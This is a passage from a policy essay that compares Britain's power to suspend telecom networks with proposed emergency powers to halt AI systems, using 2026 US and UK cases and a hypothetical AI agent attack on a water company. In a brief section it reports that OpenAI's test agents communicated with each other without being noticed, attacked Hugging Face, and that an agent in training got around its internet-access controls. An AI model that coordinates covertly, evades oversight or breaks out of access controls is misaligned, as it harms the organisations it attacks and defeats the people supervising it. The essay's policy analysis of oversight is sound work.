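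Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted its controls without ever explaining them.

This is one case, from an administration that had already quarrelled with the company. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity played a part, though his own argument does not depend on it. The episode shows that an executive can halt a leading model quickly when it wants to, but it is much weaker evidence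 of how the same officials would treat a company they liked.

### The companies' own pauses

In July, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to message each other and went unnoticed for several days. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Mondaq reports that Anthropic then checked its own agents and found similar incidents.

Both companies stopped some of their own work. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release. On 31 August Anthropic said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around controls on its internet access. It announced a pause in training, testing and some other uses of its most capable models until it was confident of better safeguards. There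 is no public sign that a government ordered any of these steps.

These pauses are good evidence that a halt power would go unused, because an official who held one in late August would have found the companies already stopping. But the August pauses covered training and testing, which customers do not pay for, and the companies chose what to pause and when to restart. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. When the government wanted a product withdrawn in June, the developer refused, according to all official accounts. It seems safest to expect companies to stop voluntarily when stopping costs them little, and to object when it costs them more.

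The July attack is evidence of a different obstacle, the difficulty of identifying which system to halt. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. Nobody could have named the system to halt until then, a week after the attack ended. Network shutdowns do not have this problem. The police at Aldgate did not need to know who the bombers were before asking O2 to close its masts.

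### How the barriers compare

Klaassen and Frazier argue that the proposals for AI kill switches leave "dangerously unclear" who would use one, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Section 132 is clearer on the first two points because it lets a minister suspend a network or service. But its conditions for use are as vague as any in the AI bills, so vagueness alone does not distinguish it from them.

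It is harder to tell an emergency from an ordinary fault in AI than in telecommunications. Ministers know roughly what a bomb threat is. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that every AI model, like all software, has flaws that need patching, and asks whether the government now has a kill switch for each one that comes to light. Anthropic likewise argued that the standard behind the June order would halt nearly all new releases if officials applied it across the industry. A vague trigger makes cautious officials hesitate, as Britain's ministers have over section 132, but it also gives bold ones room to act, somewhat as the Commerce Department did.

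British ministers may also know less about a model than about a phone network. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from Britain's AI Security Institute and given it only to vetted American organisations. A minister would find it hard to show reasonable grounds for halting a model that the government's own experts had never tested.

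Dependence is a weaker barrier to halting models than to suspending networks, at least for now. Anthropic said that the June order recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and a legal-technology company called Legion told a court that losing access was eroding its viability. An article for CEPA, a Washington think tank on European policy, argues that the cut-off hurt the people who defend computer systems. But Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running, as did other companies' models. A company that has built its software around one model loses time and money when it has to switch, but it has alternatives that a town lacks when its only mobile mast is off.

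Data centres are much more like networks in this respect. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, said in the June debate on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that the American companies Amazon and Microsoft held 70 to 80 per cent of the public cloud market, according to Westminster Brief's transcript. She said she had spent seven years asking how dependent the government was on them and found that it did not keep track. If that is still true, a minister who wanted to close one of their data centres could not quickly find out which public services would stop as a result.

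Legal doubt did not stop the June order either. Export law lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement by letter, immediately and without public consultation, as it had done to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But it is doubtful that typing a question into a model on an American server counts, because the software never leaves the country. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. He suggests the government might have treated dangerous answers from the models as controlled technology, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog replies that the letter named the two models and no particular outputs.

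Legion sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the order. The controls ended a week later. As with France's block on TikTok in New Caledonia, the shutdown had its effect before any court was likely to rule on whether it was lawful. Fear of losing in court may deter a minister who expects to be in office when the judgment arrives, but it does little to deter one who needs a shutdown for only two weeks.

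The problem of reaching systems abroad hardly arises for mobile networks, because their masts are inside the country. It is the reason the British government gave for refusing a new power to halt AI. On 11 September, after Tim Clement-Jones had proposed such a power in the Lords, the Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. It said that companies had a clear responsibility to make their products safe. Officials added that they were exploring whether further targeted measures might be necessary, and that any would have to be proportionate.

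This is a correct answer to someone who wants to rid the world of a dangerous model, but a poor one to Clement-Jones, whose amendment concerned emergencies. If a system running in Britain is attacking a British hospital, switching it off ends that attack even if the same model stays on sale in Texas. Governments also withdraw medicines that other countries still sell, because protecting their own residents is reason enough. Computer Weekly quoted Andrea Miotti of ControlAI making the narrower case that Britain "is not truly sovereign on AI" if it can't shut down threats that arise on its own soil.

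Still, the refusal is evidence that such a power might go unused. A government that thinks a shutdown would be futile is unlikely to order one, even if Parliament insists on giving it the power. Clement-Jones had argued that ministers lacked a clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown, and the government did not dispute this in its statement.

How far a halt order reaches also depends on which government issues it. The American order took two models away from users everywhere, because their developer is an American company running them on servers it controls. No British order could do that. The American government's reach also has limits. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Governments with AI developers in their own countries are likely to use a halt power most, and governments that can affect only their own residents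 are likely to use it least.

### An attack on a water company

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a water company's control system in southern England and starts changing the chemical dosing. The agent uses an American developer's commercial model, which a cloud company hosts in a data centre near Slough. Suppose also that NC12, Alex Sobel's clause on last-resort powers, had become law. Each entry in the comparison with section 132 shows whether the minister could get past that step.

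| Step | NC12 | Section 132 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the power in force? | Stalls unless ministers have already made the regulations | Yes |
| Is the threat serious enough? | May stall: one water company may not be a "catastrophic risk" | Yes: a threat to public health is enough |
| Must the minister show that AI is involved? | Yes, and that the system is widely available or serves essential services | No |
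| Does he know where the agent is running? | May stall | May stall |
| Can he show that nothing milder would work? | The clause does not ask | Likely to stall |
| Can someone carry out the order? | Yes, if the operator has the equipment and has practised | May stall: Ofcom must find every carrier that serves the building |
| Does the model stop? | Yes, in that data centre | No: it loses its connections but keeps running |

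The first obstacle to using NC12 would probably be its seriousness test, which requires a likelihood of large-scale harm. In the first hour the minister would know that one water treatment works was behaving oddly, and perhaps that an attacker had changed some settings. He would not have to wait for anyone to fall ill, but he would need some reason to think the trouble would spread. The best evidence of that would be other water companies reporting the same thing.

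Another difficulty is that NC12 covers only AI systems that are widely available or serve essential services. The developer's model plainly qualifies, but the agent, which is that model plus the attacker's own software and instructions, may serve only the attacker. If a court treated the agent as the system, the clause would not apply. If it treated the model as the system, the minister could act, but the order might cut off the model for every innocent customer the data centre served. An attacker's private copy of a published model would fall outside the definition even more easily.

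Section 132's grounds are broad enough to cover all of this, but a minister would struggle to show that a suspension was necessary. The water company could disconnect its control system from the internet and have staff run the works by hand, and the cloud company could close the attacker's account. Both steps are faster than a direction to Ofcom and affect almost nobody else. A minister might still show necessity if the attack was spreading to several companies, but some of the damage would already be done.

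NC12 does not require a shutdown to be necessary, although necessity would matter under human-rights law and regulations could add such a requirement. This makes the clause easier to use once its trigger is met, but also easier to misuse. A minister facing a real catastrophe could order a whole data centre to close when closing one account would have been enough.

Neither power would stop a second copy. If the attacker had rented machines in another country as a precaution, the attack could resume within minutes of the minister switching off the building. Even a short delay could be useful, since a water company may need only an hour to get its controls offline.

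Both routes would also start late because, as the Hugging Face attack illustrates, investigators would first have to find the source. If a water company saw strange commands arriving from an internet address, an investigator might take an hour to trace the address to a cloud company in Slough, but would need that company's help to learn which customer and which model were responsible. A company that can answer those questions can usually stop the agent as well, so in the most common version of this emergency the minister would mainly help by phoning the cloud company.

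### Design measures and the telecoms record

Six measures might make a power to halt AI easier to use well. The record of powers to suspend networks supports some of these measures more than others, and any that make it easier to issue a good order also increase the risk of a bad one.

A power that allows only one response is hard to use proportionately. Rasser proposes four levels. For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would have to patch the model and monitor it. A moderate increase in the risk of misuse would lead to conditions on release, narrower access and more logging. If users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the government would restrict access temporarily until the company had reduced the danger. Only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. Rasser argues that if these levels had existed in June, officials would have had options between doing nothing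 and switching off two models worldwide.

Graduated orders address the barriers of dependence and proportionality, and there is some support for them in telecoms. Britain used its narrower power against Huawei's equipment and left the broader one unused. Australia, however, used neither its power to stop a whole service nor its milder power to direct a company in the years the government reported. Small orders are also open to misuse because they attract little attention. An official who would not dare to shut a model down might well order a developer to log what certain users ask, and a series of such orders could amount to supervision that Parliament never approved.

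Rehearsals remove the barrier of not knowing what to do. The confused shutdown of mobile service in New York's tunnels in 2005 led directly to SOP 303, and at Aldgate the commanders hesitated partly because they did not know whether the right people had working phones. Nobody seems to have practised using section 132. A rehearsal for AI could, without switching anything off, test whether the duty officer at a data centre answers the phone, can tell a real minister from an impostor, and knows which machines run which model.

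The shutdown equipment is a bigger worry than the exercise. Anyone who broke into the secure line that NC12 would have required for the minister's orders could turn off a data centre full of hospitals' records. The title of the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) overstates the danger, but a remote off-switch is one more thing to attack. In the June debate, one MP recalled that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Requiring a person on site to carry out each order would reduce the risk of attack but add a few minutes.

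Naming the decision-maker in advance should be the easiest measure, and several telecoms cases went wrong without it. At Aldgate, one police force obtained a shutdown that the commanders of the whole response had refused, and in 2019 the organisations involved disagreed about who had turned off the Underground's Wi-Fi. The British government's amendments would let any of several senior ministers act, which could cause the same confusion. A statute could name one minister and a deputy, so that neither could assume the decision was someone else's job.

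Giving the power to one named minister also gives companies a single person to lobby. According to Rasser, the June order began with a private report from Amazon, whose chief executive took it to the Treasury secretary. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it. Rasser objects to outcomes that depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". He proposes a separate agency that would test the claim within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. It would then have 30 days to obtain independent confirmation and publish a written finding. He says 72 hours would be enough because the agency would be checking one specific claim against tests it had run before the model's release. That seems reasonable for a reported flaw like Fable's, but it would be too slow for the agent in the water company's controls,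 so a minister would still need authority to act first for a few hours.

Letting an order stand during an appeal would change less than it seems. A section 132 suspension already stays in force unless the provider wins an emergency ruling, yet nobody has used the power. The Commerce Department's June order also took effect immediately. Ministers who hold back for legal reasons appear to fear losing afterwards more than being stopped midway by a judge, so a clearer statute would help them more than letting orders stand during appeals.

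Misuse is easy to foresee, because an unlawful order that lasts a week will have done all its harm before a judge rules against it. France's highest administrative court took 11 months to rule that the TikTok block was unlawful. An order should lapse unless a judge hears the company within a few days, and the government should have to compensate the company for its losses if the order had no good grounds. Compensation might make ministers more hesitant to use the power, but that is probably acceptable for a power this drastic.

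Annual reports of non-use help keep officials from forgetting that a power exists, though they do not remove any barrier on the day of an emergency. Somebody has to look up the section each year and confirm that no one used it, as happened with Australia's reports. Those reports are also the only good official evidence of non-use in any country with a suspension power. In Britain, readers have to infer non-use from the reports on section 132. An AI report would be more useful if it also counted the orders that ministers considered and rejected, because nearly every argument about whether restraint in telecoms was wise lacks that evidence.

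Repeated reports of zero orders can come to look like a failure, though the danger is mild. Jill Slay's review of Australia's infrastructure law criticised the government for weak enforcement, and ministers facing that kind of criticism might issue an order just to have one to report. Publishing the reasons for rejected orders, with sensitive details removed, would make it easier to defend issuing none.

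Expiry dates make a first order easier to give, because ordering a shutdown that ends on a set date is less risky for a minister than having to decide when to end it. An expiry date would also have forced an explanation in June. The published accounts of the Commerce letter mention no end date, and the company waited 18 days for a decision that came without reasons. Under Rasser's scheme, the burden would be on the government, and an order would lapse if the government missed a deadline.

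India's experience is the main reason for caution, since officials in Manipur got round the 15-day limit by issuing one short order after another. A ban on renewing an order without new evidence would deal with that better than a shorter limit. Expiry is also a problem for AI because a dangerous system does not become safe when an order runs out. NC12's conditions for reopening a data centre would have protected the public, but they could have prolonged a shutdown if officials were slow to accept the operator's repairs. An order could combine an expiry date with such conditions by letting the data centre reopen to its other customers on that date, while the model in question stayed off until an independent tester had checked the repair.
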